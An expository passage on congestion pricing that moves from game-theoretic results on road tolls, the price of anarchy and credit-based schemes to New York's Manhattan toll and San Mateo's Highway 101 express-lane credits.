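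Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, helps explain why one price per road is enough. Take the optimal traffic on each road as a quota, and assign drivers to routes within the quotas so that the total money value of their time is as low as possible. Each quota then has a shadow price, which is the amount the total would fall if the road had room for one more car. If the authority charges that price as the toll, every driver's assigned route is also their cheapest. In the two-group example, where an hour is worth 3 to the high group and 1 to the low group, one more place on the variable road would save a low-group driver half an hour, worth 0.5, and one place fewer would delay a high-group driver by half an hour, worth 1.5. Any toll from 0.5 to 1.5 is therefore optimal.

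Optimal tolls can be very large compared with the travel time that remains. If the variable road takes $x^4$ hours and all drivers are alike, the optimum averages 0.47 hours, but the toll is worth 0.8 hours and everyone's time plus toll is still an hour. Cole and colleagues asked which populations never face tolls out of proportion to their travel time. Order the drivers from least to most sensitive to money, and let α(a) be the sensitivity of the driver at position a between 0 and 1. Time plus toll never needs to exceed ρ times the travel time if and only if

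$$\int_0^z \alpha(a)\,da \;\le\; (\rho-1)\,\alpha(z)\,(1-z) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

(at a jump in α, the value just below z counts). The left side measures how much the toll hurts the drivers who stay and pay. The right side is large only if the few who leave are so sensitive to money that a tiny toll moves them. The condition holds only if sensitivity grows without limit towards the top of the order, so no population with finitely many types satisfies it. The calculation treats the toll as a pure loss, so it is another argument for refunds.

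### Tolls that make traffic worse

A fixed toll can do harm if the authority misjudges how much drivers value their time. When the fixed road takes 1.8 hours, the optimal toll on the variable road is worth 0.9 hours, or 18 dollars if drivers value an hour at 20 dollars. If they value it at 10 dollars, the toll is equivalent to 1.8 hours of travel. Everyone moves to the fixed road, and the average trip lengthens from 1 hour to 1.8.

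A toll that varies with traffic does less damage. Suppose the authority charges 20x dollars when a share x of the drivers uses the variable road. For drivers who value an hour at 10 dollars, the toll is equivalent to 2x hours of travel. Traffic settles at x = 0.6, where the travel time plus the toll, 3x hours, equals the 1.8 hours on the other road. The average trip then takes 1.08 hours, which is still longer than with no toll.

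Brown and Marden study tolls that depend only on a road's own delay function and its current traffic, which they call network-agnostic. An authority that used them would not need to recalculate every toll when a storm closed a bridge.

Marginal-cost tolls can take this form, but they can backfire when drivers' sensitivities differ. In Brown and Marden's example, two units of drivers travel between the same two places. Two of the roads are variable and take x hours when x units of drivers use them. There are four routes:

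- The upper route is the first variable road followed by a fixed one-hour road.
- The lower route is a fixed one-hour road followed by the second variable road.
- The zigzag route uses both variable roads, with an instant link between them.
- The bypass is a separate road that takes three hours.

Without tolls, half the drivers take the upper route and half the lower. Each trip takes two hours, for a total of 4, which is also the optimum. Now the authority charges marginal-cost tolls on the variable roads. Suppose that half the drivers do not care about tolls and the other half count a toll worth an hour as a full hour. One possible equilibrium has all the indifferent drivers on the zigzag, which puts one unit of traffic on each variable road. The sensitive drivers then face these choices:

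| Route | Travel time | Time plus toll for a sensitive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Zigzag | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Bypass | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The indifferent drivers gain nothing, since they still spend two hours. But each of them now uses both busy roads instead of one, which keeps the tolls high enough to push the other drivers onto the bypass. Total travel time rises from 4 to 5.

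Several routes tie in this example, but the result does not depend on the ties. Brown and Marden's proof uses slightly different travel times, for which the sensitive drivers strictly prefer the bypass. In that version the other drivers also mind the toll, though much less. With marginal-cost tolls and some drivers one eighth as sensitive as the rest, the total rises from 4.5 to 5.

Brown and Marden measure this danger with the perversity index of a toll rule, which is the largest possible value, over all networks and all mixes of drivers, of

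$$\frac{\text{total travel time with the tolls}}{\text{total travel time without them}}.$$

The price of anarchy has the same numerator but divides by the optimum. An index of 1 means the rule never makes traffic worse. The example shows that the index of marginal-cost tolls is at least 1.25.

No other network-agnostic rule avoids this problem. Brown and Marden prove that a rule with an index of 1 must charge a·c(x) + b·x·c′(x), a weighted sum of the road's travel time and its marginal-cost toll. If b is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and changes nobody's choice of route. If b is positive, the toll makes some version of the six-road network worse. So, if some drivers may be almost indifferent to money, any rule that improves the worst case must make some network worse.

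When the routes are parallel and share no roads, marginal-cost tolls never make traffic worse if the authority sets them for the drivers who are most sensitive to money. In the 1.8-hour example, an authority that cannot tell whether an hour is worth 10 or 20 dollars should charge 10x dollars. If an hour is worth 10 dollars, traffic reaches the optimum, with an average travel time of 0.99 hours. If it is worth 20, everyone stays on the variable road and the average remains one hour.

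This caution reduces the benefit. With linear delays and parallel roads, the price of anarchy under such tolls is

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta-\frac{(1+\beta)^2}{4}},$$

where β is the lowest sensitivity divided by the highest. It is about 1.07 if drivers' values of time differ by a factor of two and 1.25 if they differ by a factor of ten, compared with 1.33 without a toll.

Very high tolls can overcome the differences between drivers. If each road's toll is a large multiple of its full marginal cost, meaning the travel time plus the delay to others, drivers care mostly about the toll. Even drivers with very different values of time then look for the route with the lowest marginal cost, as the optimum requires. Brown and Marden showed in an earlier paper that this brings traffic close to the optimum without knowledge of the network, provided that no driver's sensitivity to tolls is too close to zero.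 A city using this method would have to collect and return enormous sums.

### When each driver matters

With a finite number of drivers, the price of anarchy for linear delays is 2.5 instead of 4/3. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) looked for the tolls that reduce it most. They assume that all drivers weigh time against money in the same way, so the authority lacks only knowledge of the network and of people's destinations. A local toll uses only the road's own delay function, while a global toll can use information about the whole network.

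| Delays | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll that never changes | Best local toll that varies with traffic | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| Fourth power | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

For linear delays, the best local toll performs within one percent of the best global toll. Even a constant charge achieves most of the improvement, although it does much worse when delays rise steeply. These results are for the worst case over all possible networks, and a particular city could do far better.

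Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local toll with a linear program. They first compute a toll for each basic delay function, such as x or x². The toll on a road whose delay is 3x + 2x² is then three times the first toll plus twice the second. Smoothness, the standard way to bound the price of anarchy, is exact when the drivers' costs add up to total travel time. With tolls, the costs no longer add up to travel time, and Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, showed that the standard bound can then be too pessimistic and developed a corrected version that gives exact values.

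The marginal-cost toll does worse than no toll in this setting, as an example with two drivers shows. Roads P and Q both lead to the city, and each takes one hour for one car and two hours for two. The first driver lives beside P and the second beside Q, and each needs 1.9 hours to reach the other road. Their travel times total 2 hours if each uses the road beside their home, and 5.8 hours if each uses the other's road.

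Without tolls, the swapped pattern cannot last, because the first driver can return to P and share it with the second, which takes 2 hours instead of 2.9. A marginal-cost toll adds a charge worth one hour for the delay this causes the second driver. Returning then costs the equivalent of 3 hours, so both drivers stay where they are, and the total is almost three times the optimum.

The optimum is always an equilibrium under this toll as well, so the toll's price of stability, the ratio for the best equilibrium, is 1. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) evaluates taxes by both ratios. Which one matters more depends on how likely drivers are to get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows on a fixed network, so the ratio of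 3 is a poor guide to how the toll performs on a busy highway.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, offer another reason not to read too much into the worst cases. Their stability margin measures how strongly drivers prefer their equilibrium routes. It adds up the increase in travel time plus tolls that each driver would face by switching alone to their route in the optimum, then divides the sum by total travel time at the worst equilibrium.

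In the two-driver example, suppose reaching the other road takes r hours. The swapped pattern then takes 1 + r times as long as the optimum, and its stability margin is (2 − r)/(1 + r). At r = 1, the pattern takes twice as long and the margin is 0.5. At r = 2, it takes three times as long and the margin is zero, because each driver's total would be exactly 3 hours whether they stayed or switched. If one driver switches back, the other does better by switching too, which brings traffic to the optimum.

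Hill and colleagues prove that, for local tolls that combine across delay functions in the way described above, every driver in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio is indifferent between their equilibrium route and their optimal one. A small payment could therefore disrupt the worst patterns. Moderately bad patterns can be harder to disrupt, like the one at r = 1, where a driver who switched alone would lose an hour. Hill and colleagues also give a linear program that bounds the ratio for any given margin, although its size grows exponentially with the number of drivers.

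### Treating identical drivers identically

The tolls so far charge everyone on a road the same amount. An authority might do better by treating drivers differently, and Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan (2023), in *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*, worked out how much it loses by treating them alike. In a weighted game, some players add more traffic than others, as a truck does compared with a car. An intervention is any change to players' costs or options. It is fair if players with the same weight and the same options get the same treatment. This requirement is mild because it doesn't restrict how the authority treats trucks relative to cars.

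Treating all drivers alike limits what any authority can achieve. Suppose that m identical drivers choose among m identical roads, and each road takes x hours to drive when x cars use it. The optimum puts one car on each road, for a total of m hours. A fair intervention leaves the drivers in identical positions, and a theorem by John Nash guarantees an equilibrium in which they all choose at random with the same probabilities. At best, each driver picks each road with probability 1/m. Some roads then get several cars and others none, so the expected total is 2 − 1/m times the optimum. This ratio is 1.5 for two drivers, who end up on the same road half the time, and it approaches 2 as the number of drivers grows.

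For a general delay function ℓ, the number of cars on a road approaches a Poisson random variable P with mean 1, and no fair intervention can guarantee a price of anarchy below

$$\rho = \sup_{t>0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,tP\,\ell(tP)\,\right]}{t\,\ell(t)}.$$

This is 2 for linear delays, 5 for quadratic ones and 52 for fourth-power ones, the same as for the global tolls in the table. The bound depends on drivers choosing at random and independently. The same game also has equilibria with one car on each road, and commuters who meet every morning might well settle into one. The bound shows only that a fair authority cannot rule out the random outcome.

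Fischer and colleagues then designed a tax that meets the bound. A computer first finds a planned load for every road by solving a relaxed version of the routing problem, in which each driver can be split among several routes. For linear delays, the tax is the planned load times the slope of the delay function. This has the same form as the marginal-cost toll but does not change with actual traffic. In the example of roads P and Q, both roads would charge a constant toll worth one hour. Returning home would then cost no more in tolls than staying away, so the swapped pattern could survive only if reaching the other road took an hour or less. For steeper delays, the tax also rises with actual traffic. All vehicles on a road pay the same tax regardless of weight, though the definition allows less equal treatment.

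An unfair authority could in principle beat the bound by calculating the optimum and telling each driver where to go, but the calculation is hard. Fischer and colleagues prove that finding a traffic pattern guaranteed to be within any factor smaller than ρ of the optimum is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a very large class of problems thought to be hard can also be solved quickly. An authority that could quickly compute an intervention that beat the bound could also quickly compute an equilibrium under it, and so solve the hard problem. For authorities with realistic computing power, treating identical drivers identically therefore does not worsen the best possible worst-case guarantee. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) had already shown that taxes match the best efficient algorithm when all drivers have equal weight.

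Charging every driver the same toll does not give them equal trips, since some still end up on the slow road. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good*, suggest that navigation apps could offer only routes whose travel times are within a chosen factor of each other, although finding the best such traffic pattern can also be NP-hard. This approach would depend on drivers not looking for faster roads on their own.

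Tolls can enforce a similar limit without that condition. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2022) computes traffic patterns between the user equilibrium and the system optimum, along with tolls that make selfish drivers follow them. In the two-road example, these tolls are a fraction of the marginal-cost toll. Charging a quarter of it is enough to keep the slow trip within 1.25 times the length of the fast one. At that toll, 80 percent of drivers take the variable road, and the two trips differ by 12 minutes.

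If drivers value time differently, the toll only has to move the fifth who value it least to the slow road. It equals what the driver in that group who values time most would pay to save 12 minutes, which is $2 if that driver values an hour at $10. The people who value time least still take the slow road, but their trip is 12 minutes longer than the others' instead of 30.

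## New York's charge for driving into Manhattan

Since January 2025, New York has charged drivers a flat daytime price to enter the southern part of Manhattan. The price does not depend on which streets they use or how much delay they cause, so the charge is far simpler than the tolls in the theory.

### From 1952 to a $9 toll

In 1952, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging more at busy times, at first for the New York subway. The city applied the idea to cars in Manhattan almost 73 years later, according to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025). Earlier proposals to charge drivers failed in 2008 and 2015. Opponents feared harm to small businesses and to people in the other boroughs who depend on driving to Manhattan.

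A 2019 state law authorized the toll, and officials planned a peak price of $15. In June 2024, weeks before the start, Governor Kathy Hochul postponed it indefinitely. The program returned in November at $9, and charging began on January 5, 2025. Elokda and colleagues consider even $15 a cautious estimate of the price that would clear the streets, so $9 is a political compromise.

The zone covers Manhattan from 60th Street south. Drivers can still pass it for free on the highways along its edges, the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway. Peak hours run from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives these peak charges:

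| Vehicle | Peak charge |
|---|---|
| Car | $9 per day |
| Motorcycle | $4.50 per day |
| Truck or bus | $14.40 to $21.60, depending on size |
| Taxi | $0.75 per trip |
| Ride-hail car, such as Uber or Lyft | $1.50 per trip |

At night a car pays $2.25. Emergency vehicles, city buses and qualifying vehicles for people with disabilities pay nothing. Low-income drivers get half off the peak toll, but only after their tenth peak trip in a month. A low-income driver who makes 21 peak trips in a month pays $139.50 instead of $189, or 26 percent less. One who drives in twice a week gets no discount.

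The revenue goes to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subways, buses and commuter trains, and is not refunded to drivers. The toll makes possible $15 billion of investment in railcars, signals and the Second Avenue Subway, according to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026). In October 2026 work began on a $1.9 billion subway project that the toll helps to pay for. According to Knapp's *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade* (2026), it is the largest replacement of signals and track in the MTA's history, and some of the old equipment dates from the 1930s.

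### The fight in court

In February 2025, a month after the toll began, the Trump administration withdrew the federal approval it had received under President Biden. New York kept charging and the MTA sued. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA, and the federal Department of Transportation appealed in June. According to *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026), the department argues that the dispute concerns a contract and belongs in a specialized claims court, and that an agency may always reconsider an approval it has given.

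The appeal was still pending at the end of November 2026. By then, according to *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026), the MTA had successfully defended the toll in eight other federal lawsuits and one state lawsuit. In July the same appeals court rejected a challenge by two suburban counties, which had argued that the toll discriminates and restricts the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*).

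The federal position has since become less clear. Nessen (2026) reports in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that on November 18 the government offered large cities $100 million in grants to fight congestion, and listed "congestion, cordon, and parking pricing programs" among the uses. The department later deleted those words from its website. The MTA's lawyer has cited the grants to the appeals court as evidence that federal priorities have not changed. The grants may be weak evidence of this, because the law requires the department to invite such applications but not to approve any.

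### How much faster the roads became

Any estimate of the toll's effect depends on a guess about what traffic would have done without it. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) bases this guess on other cities, using road speeds from Google Maps and a method called generalized synthetic control. The method first finds changes in speed that the comparison cities share, such as seasonal ones. It then uses data from before the toll to measure how strongly New York follows each of these shared changes, and projects New York's speeds as if the toll had never started. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected speeds.

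The toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. In an earlier version of the work, Cook and colleagues estimated that speeds rose by 15 percent and that trips to and within the zone took about 8 percent less time. Shop spending and foot traffic hardly changed.

Roads outside the zone also became faster, especially those leading into it, although the toll could have pushed traffic onto them. Each car that no longer goes to Manhattan frees space on every road it would have used, including roads without a toll. Cook and colleagues say the effect is this large because removing a few cars from a crowded road raises speeds a great deal.

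Drivers who avoid the zone save a combined 461,000 hours a week, according to Gizmodo's account of the study. Each of their trips is only about eight seconds shorter, but they make more than 100 times as many trips as drivers going through Manhattan. Cook and colleagues value the gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more, not counting any benefit from the revenue. Most New York drivers whose trips became faster pay nothing, unlike in the two-road example, where everyone whose trip gets faster pays the toll.

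This larger total is also less certain than the gain inside the zone. Eight seconds is about 0.7 percent of a twenty-minute trip, so an error of less than one percent in the projection could hide the whole effect or make one appear where there was none.

The official figures compare traffic before and after the toll, without comparison cities. In the first year, the MTA counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone, a fall of 11 percent. Its toll readers recorded nothing before the toll began, so the earlier level must come from other counts. Slides from a 2026 webinar of the Transportation Research Board (TRB), a US research body, give a fall of 8 to 14 percent and toll revenue of $578 million for 2025. That is less than $3 for each vehicle that entered, partly because a car pays only once a day and taxis pay by the trip.

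Speeds rose much less than the number of cars fell. According to *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*, the MTA's first-year report gives speed gains of 4 percent on weekdays and 6.2 percent on weekends inside the zone, and of up to 51 percent at rush hour on the crossings into it. The TRB slides show a gain of only 1 percent for trips that stay inside the zone. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that fewer vehicles are now entering than in the first year, but that yellow taxi speeds, the city's own measure, have fallen.

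These figures are consistent with the 11 percent estimate from Cook and colleagues if Manhattan speeds, which rose by 1 to 4 percent with the toll, would have fallen by 6 to 9 percent without it. That is a steep fall for such a short period, and some of the gap may come from differences in the trips each source measures. Drivers in Manhattan can notice the small rise, but the larger effect can be seen only by comparing Manhattan with other cities.

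### A study with too few counters

Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, compared the number of cars on streets in the zone with the number on Manhattan streets north of it. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change outside the zone from the change inside, which cancels out influences on both, such as bad weather. The main result is a 41.7 percent fall in traffic, about twice the fall Stockholm achieved with its toll.

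The fall is much smaller in the raw counts. Average traffic at the counters in the zone fell 15 percent, from 1,447 vehicles an hour to 1,230, while traffic north of the zone rose 4 percent. That is a relative fall of about 18 percent. The headline figure is higher because Prajapati used logarithms, which measure proportional changes, so a quiet hour that goes from 20 cars to 10 counts as much as a busy one that goes from 2,000 to 1,000.

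The data are also very limited. Only three counting sites lie in the zone, and two of them cover opposite directions of the approach to one bridge. Adding together the days counted at each site gives 15 days before the toll and nine after it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 76 percent to a rise of 44 percent. When Prajapati repeated the calculation as if the toll had started a year earlier, the result was a fall of 64 percent, although there was no toll then. Prajapati acknowledges these problems, and the study adds little to the MTA's count.

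Prajapati also found 25 percent more traffic on bridges, which could mean drivers were going around the zone. But that sample has three counting sites and mixes bridge approaches inside the zone with bridges to the Bronx. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) compared places near the 60th Street boundary and found little sign of displaced traffic. They also found that ambulance trips became 5 to 6 percent faster.

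### What a flat price gives up

A marginal-cost toll would vary by time of day and by road. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* uses a model of the weekday morning rush into the zone to estimate the loss from a toll that doesn't vary with the time of day.

In the model, people want to arrive at different times and choose between a car and the subway. Traffic flow peaks at a certain number of cars and drops beyond it. The subway has a fixed cost in money, time and discomfort, and driving on empty roads has a lower one. Nobody will drive if the toll and the delay together exceed the difference. If the city sets a flat toll equal to that difference, queues disappear, because even a short one would send drivers to the subway.

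The toll that raises the most money over time is as high as the flat toll in the middle of the rush but falls gradually at either end. The lower tolls attract people who are willing to drive a little earlier or later than they would like. With a flat toll, these people take the subway and the city collects no toll from them.

How much a flat toll loses compared with a varying one depends on how unpleasant people find the subway. If a minute of subway travel is as bad as 1.5 to 5 minutes of driving, the best flat toll raises up to 20 percent less revenue than a varying one, and the total cost of travel is at most 8 percent above the minimum. At the actual price of $9, the toll raises 97 percent of the maximum revenue, and the extra travel cost is below 1 percent.

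That last result uses the discomfort value, 1.83, at which $9 is the best flat toll, so it does not show that $9 is the right price. If people dislike the subway more than that, the best toll would be higher and the loss from a flat toll would be larger.

Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, tested every point in the week at which the price changes and found that drivers shifted their trips only around 5 a.m. on weekdays, when about 5.75 percent did so. The price then stays the same for sixteen hours, so it gives nobody a reason to travel at 10 a.m. instead of 8:30.

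Ignoring the differences between roads probably does more harm, but the model leaves this out because it treats the zone as a single system in which all trips are equally long. New York charges cars for entering the zone, so a car that drives two blocks to a garage pays the same $9 as one that circles Midtown all day, and a car that never leaves the zone pays nothing.

The charges for taxis and ride-hail cars widen this gap. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme costs people in their own cars much more than taxi and ride-hail passengers, although private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A commuter who drives fifteen minutes to a garage in the morning and fifteen minutes out in the evening pays $9. Someone who makes the same two trips by Uber pays $3 but adds as much traffic, or more if the driver cruises between passengers. Ostrovsky and Yang call this unfair and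 say it also makes the toll less effective.

The TRB slides support the second point. Uber and Lyft trips fell from 2.89 million a month in 2024 to 2.71 million in 2025, but taxi trips rose from 1.24 million to 1.40 million. The combined total hardly changed, which may help explain why trips inside the zone are barely faster.

### Whether the toll is unfair to the poor

The toll is a heavy charge for a poor person who has to drive into Manhattan. With the discount, a commuter who earns $30,000 and enters on 21 weekdays a month pays $1,674 a year, or 5.6 percent of income. A commuter who earns $150,000 and makes the same trips pays the full $2,268, or 1.5 percent.

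The time saved is unlikely to make up for the toll. If the trip used to take an hour each way, an 8 percent cut saves just under ten minutes a day. The full toll is then worth paying only for drivers who value an hour of their time at $56 or more, and the discounted toll only for those who value it at about $42 or more. Most of the gain that Cook and colleagues measured goes to people who never pay the toll.

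Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning, accepts that tolls weigh more on the poor but denies that free roads are any fairer. To benefit from a free road, he argues in *The Fairness of Congestion Pricing* (Manville, 2019), a person must first buy, insure and fuel a car. Free roads therefore help people in proportion to what they can already spend. He supports this with figures on who drives in the morning peak:

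| Households | Share of population, ten most congested US urban areas | Share of their peak-hour car commuters | Share of US urban population | Share of morning-peak freeway trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 14% | 4% | 19% | 11% |
| Above $150,000 a year | 15% | 28% | 21% | 31% |

Manville adds that congestion also keeps people from traveling. A landscaper stuck in traffic may miss a second job and can't get the lost time back, whereas a government can give toll money to those who need it. Cities charge for water and electricity and help poor households with the bills, and few people call the charges unfair.

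His numbers are evidence against the claim that tolls fall mainly on the poor, since most peak-hour drivers are not poor. But the landscaper is still worse off unless some of the money reaches him. The numbers are also national figures from 2009 and 2011, and people are less likely to drive into Manhattan than on an ordinary American freeway because of parking and the good subway.

In New York, Cook and colleagues first found no significant difference in speed gains between richer and poorer neighborhoods. According to a summary by Portugal's Public Policy Institute (2025), they later found that the gains were, if anything, largest in the poorest fifth of areas, where the median household income averages about $44,500. Poorer areas therefore share in the faster roads, but these findings don't show who pays the toll. Cars, taxis and ride-hail vehicles bring in over 90 percent of the revenue,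 and the MTA only occasionally reports how much comes from each.

Most of the compensation goes to people who use public transport. According to the MTA, ridership from January to May 2025 was 7 percent higher on the subway and 12 percent higher on buses than a year earlier. Poor New Yorkers who already took the train get better service and pay no toll, but a poor driver with no usable train gets only the discount after the tenth trip.

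Manville's argument about pollution has less support. In the ten urban areas, 20 percent of people living within 1,000 feet of a freeway are poor, compared with 13 percent elsewhere, and they are more likely to have no car. Manville argues that cheaper driving therefore harms them and a toll should help. The MTA reports 22 percent less pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues compared New York with other cities and found little effect on air quality.

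People in the Bronx had feared that trucks would avoid the zone by driving through their streets. A traffic study found no sign of this, according to *New Studies Confirm*, a page by the New York League of Conservation Voters, which supports the toll. The same page says that trips from the Bronx into the zone became 4.5 percent faster. Speeds for Long Island drivers rose by 2.3 percent. The people who lose most are those from any borough who still have to drive into the zone but value the time they save at less than the toll.

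Manville also objects that free roads treat every trip alike. He asks whether it is fair that a woman on her way to give birth sits in traffic behind someone going out for potato chips. A $9 toll keeps some unimportant trips off the road, but who still drives depends on income as well as urgency.

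## Travel credits for low-income drivers on a California express lane

On Highway 101 south of San Francisco, drivers can pay to use an express lane or use the slower lanes for free. The toll changes with traffic, so it tracks the delay each car causes more closely than New York's flat charge does. Since 2022, the agency that runs the lane has given low-income residents credit toward the toll.

### The lane and the credit

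The express lanes cover 22 miles of San Mateo County. The southern stretch, a converted carpool lane, opened in February 2022, and the northern stretch, a new lane, opened in March 2023. The toll applies on weekdays from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. and is meant to keep traffic moving at 45 miles an hour or more. Vehicles with three or more people travel free, and those with two pay half.

Critics call such lanes "Lexus lanes", complaining that wealthy drivers buy a quick trip while poorer drivers sit in free lanes that the toll has made more crowded. The toll has reached $20 on a stretch of about ten miles (Stone, 2025, *Express lane charges reach $20 on parts of Hwy 101*). But in 2024, 56 percent of tolls were under $3 and 9 percent were over $12.

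The credit program began in April 2022. Under the original rules, published by San Mateo 101 Express Lanes, low-income residents could choose either a one-time $100 toll credit or $100 a year on a public transport card. By August 2024, when the agency had just doubled the amount to $200, almost 2,000 people had joined, according to the San Mateo County Transportation Authority's *Next generation of groundbreaking Community Transportation Benefits Program seeks qualified vendors* (2024). That is a small number for such a busy road, and it includes people who chose the transport card and may never have used the lane.

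The agency has since replaced both options with the Go Card, a prepaid card worth $200. The City of Menlo Park's *Eligible participants can receive $200 prepaid card through Go Card* (2025) lists express lanes, toll bridges, buses, trains, ferries and shared bikes among the card's uses. Stone gives the income limit as $81,000 a year. A year's card pays for ten trips at the $20 toll.

An evaluation in the San Mateo County Transportation Authority's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) found that average speeds rose between 2018 and 2024, by 7 to 13 miles an hour in the express lanes and by 1 to 7 in the free lanes. The free-lane gains seem to answer the complaint that those lanes suffer, but the largest gains came on the northern stretch, where an extra lane would have helped even without a toll, and traffic in 2023 was about 10 percent below its 2019 level. An earlier report, described by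 Ionescu (2024) in *Traffic Slower Near Bay Area Express Lanes*, found that the free lanes had slowed at some times and places. The evaluation also compares lanes rather than drivers, so it doesn't show how much low-income people gained.

### Some drivers pay cash and others spend credit

*Credit-Based Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Lazarus and colleagues, 2022) models this arrangement as two roads, the express lane and the free lanes, which both slow down as traffic grows. Drivers make the same trip on each of $T$ days. On day $t$, the express lane takes $c_1(x_{1,t})$ hours and costs a toll $\tau_t$, while the free lanes take $c_2(x_{2,t})$ hours, where $x_{1,t}$ and $x_{2,t}$ are the traffic on each road.

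Drivers above the income limit pay cash. Each day they compare the toll with the value of the time it saves, so one day's choice has no effect on the next. Drivers below the limit receive a credit budget B, which they can spend only on the toll and which expires after T days. The model assumes that they never pay cash. If $v_t$ is such a driver's value of time on day t and $z_t$ is the share of that day's trip made in the express lane (or the probability of using it), the driver solves

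$$\min_{0\le z_t\le 1}\ \sum_t v_t\left[z_t\,c_1(x_{1,t}) + (1-z_t)\,c_2(x_{2,t})\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t \tau_t z_t \le B.$$

The best plan ranks the days by the value of the time saved per dollar of toll,

$$\frac{v_t\,\left(c_2(x_{2,t})-c_1(x_{1,t})\right)}{\tau_t},$$

and spends the credit from the top of the list until it runs out. Suppose the toll is $10 every day, the lane always saves 12 minutes, and a driver has $20 of credit for the week. The driver uses the lane on the two days when time matters most. Since the credit has no other use, the driver weighs one day's urgency against another's, and not time against money.

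An equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which cash drivers take the lane that is cheaper for them each day, credit drivers follow a best spending plan, and these choices produce the travel times that everyone is responding to. Write y for the whole pattern, listing how much of each group uses each lane on each day, and F(y) for the matching list of costs, with tolls included only for cash drivers. Then y* is an equilibrium if and only if

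$$F(y^*)\cdot(y-y^*)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every pattern y that respects the credit budgets. In words, no group could lower its costs by changing its plan at the current travel times. A standard theorem guarantees that such a pattern exists, because travel times change continuously with traffic and the allowed patterns form a closed, bounded set in which any mixture of two allowed patterns is also allowed.

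There may be several equilibria, since two groups of drivers can swap days, but they all put the same number of cars in each lane on each day. To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, A and B, and that on some days the express lane was fuller in A. The lane saves less time on those days in A, so no more cash drivers pay for it than in B, and the extra cars must belong to credit drivers. Some group of credit drivers therefore spends more on those days in A than in B. Its budget is the same, so it must spend less on the other days, when the lane saves at least as much time in A as in B. That group would have moved credit away from days when the lane was no worse and towards days when it was worse, which cannot be a best plan. (A group with credit to spare in B was already using the lane whenever it was faster, so it has no reason to use it more in A.)

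### When more credit makes trips slower

Jalota and colleagues proved that raising the toll on one day never increases that day's express-lane traffic, and that raising the credit never reduces express-lane traffic on any day. Both results agree with common sense, but the researchers also found two counterintuitive effects.

A higher toll on one day can reduce express lane traffic on another. Suppose credit drivers receive $150 to spend over ten Mondays and ten Tuesdays, and the toll is $10. Cash drivers are in a hurry on Mondays and all use the express lane, but none use it on Tuesdays. The lane therefore saves more time on Tuesdays, so credit drivers use it every Tuesday, for $100, and spend the other $50 on five Mondays. If the Tuesday toll rises to $12 and the lane still saves more time per dollar that day, they pay $120 for their Tuesdays and can afford only three Mondays. Monday's express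 lane traffic falls although Monday's toll has not changed. Cash drivers would never cause this, because they decide each day separately.

Travel credits make the lane harder to manage. Tolls that bring demand to a chosen level every day are sure to exist only if raising the toll on one day does not reduce demand on another. Once many drivers use credits, there may be no set of tolls that guarantees a certain speed every day.

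More credit can also harm the people who receive it. Suppose the variable road in the two-road example is an express lane with a $1 toll, and every driver has credit. If each driver gets $1 every two days, half of them use the lane each day, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If each gets $2, everyone can use the lane every day, and the trip takes an hour. A single driver would gain from extra credit, but when everyone gets it, the lane fills up. Jalota and colleagues proved that more credit can leave its recipients worse off even when other drivers pay cash.

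### How the best credit depends on the planner's aim

To find good tolls and credits for Highway 101, Jalota and colleagues assumed that each credit driver values time equally every day. The equilibrium then minimizes

$$\sum_t\left[\sum_e\int_0^{x_{e,t}} c_e(s)\,ds+\sum_{g\,\text{paying cash}}\frac{\tau_t\,y_{1,t}^g}{v_{t,g}}\right]$$

within the credit budgets. This is the expression that Beckmann used for ordinary tolls, except that the toll counts only for cash drivers. A computer solved it in about nine seconds for each design, so they could try every combination of tolls from $0 to $20 and credits from $0 to $90 for five working days, in steps of $1 and $5.

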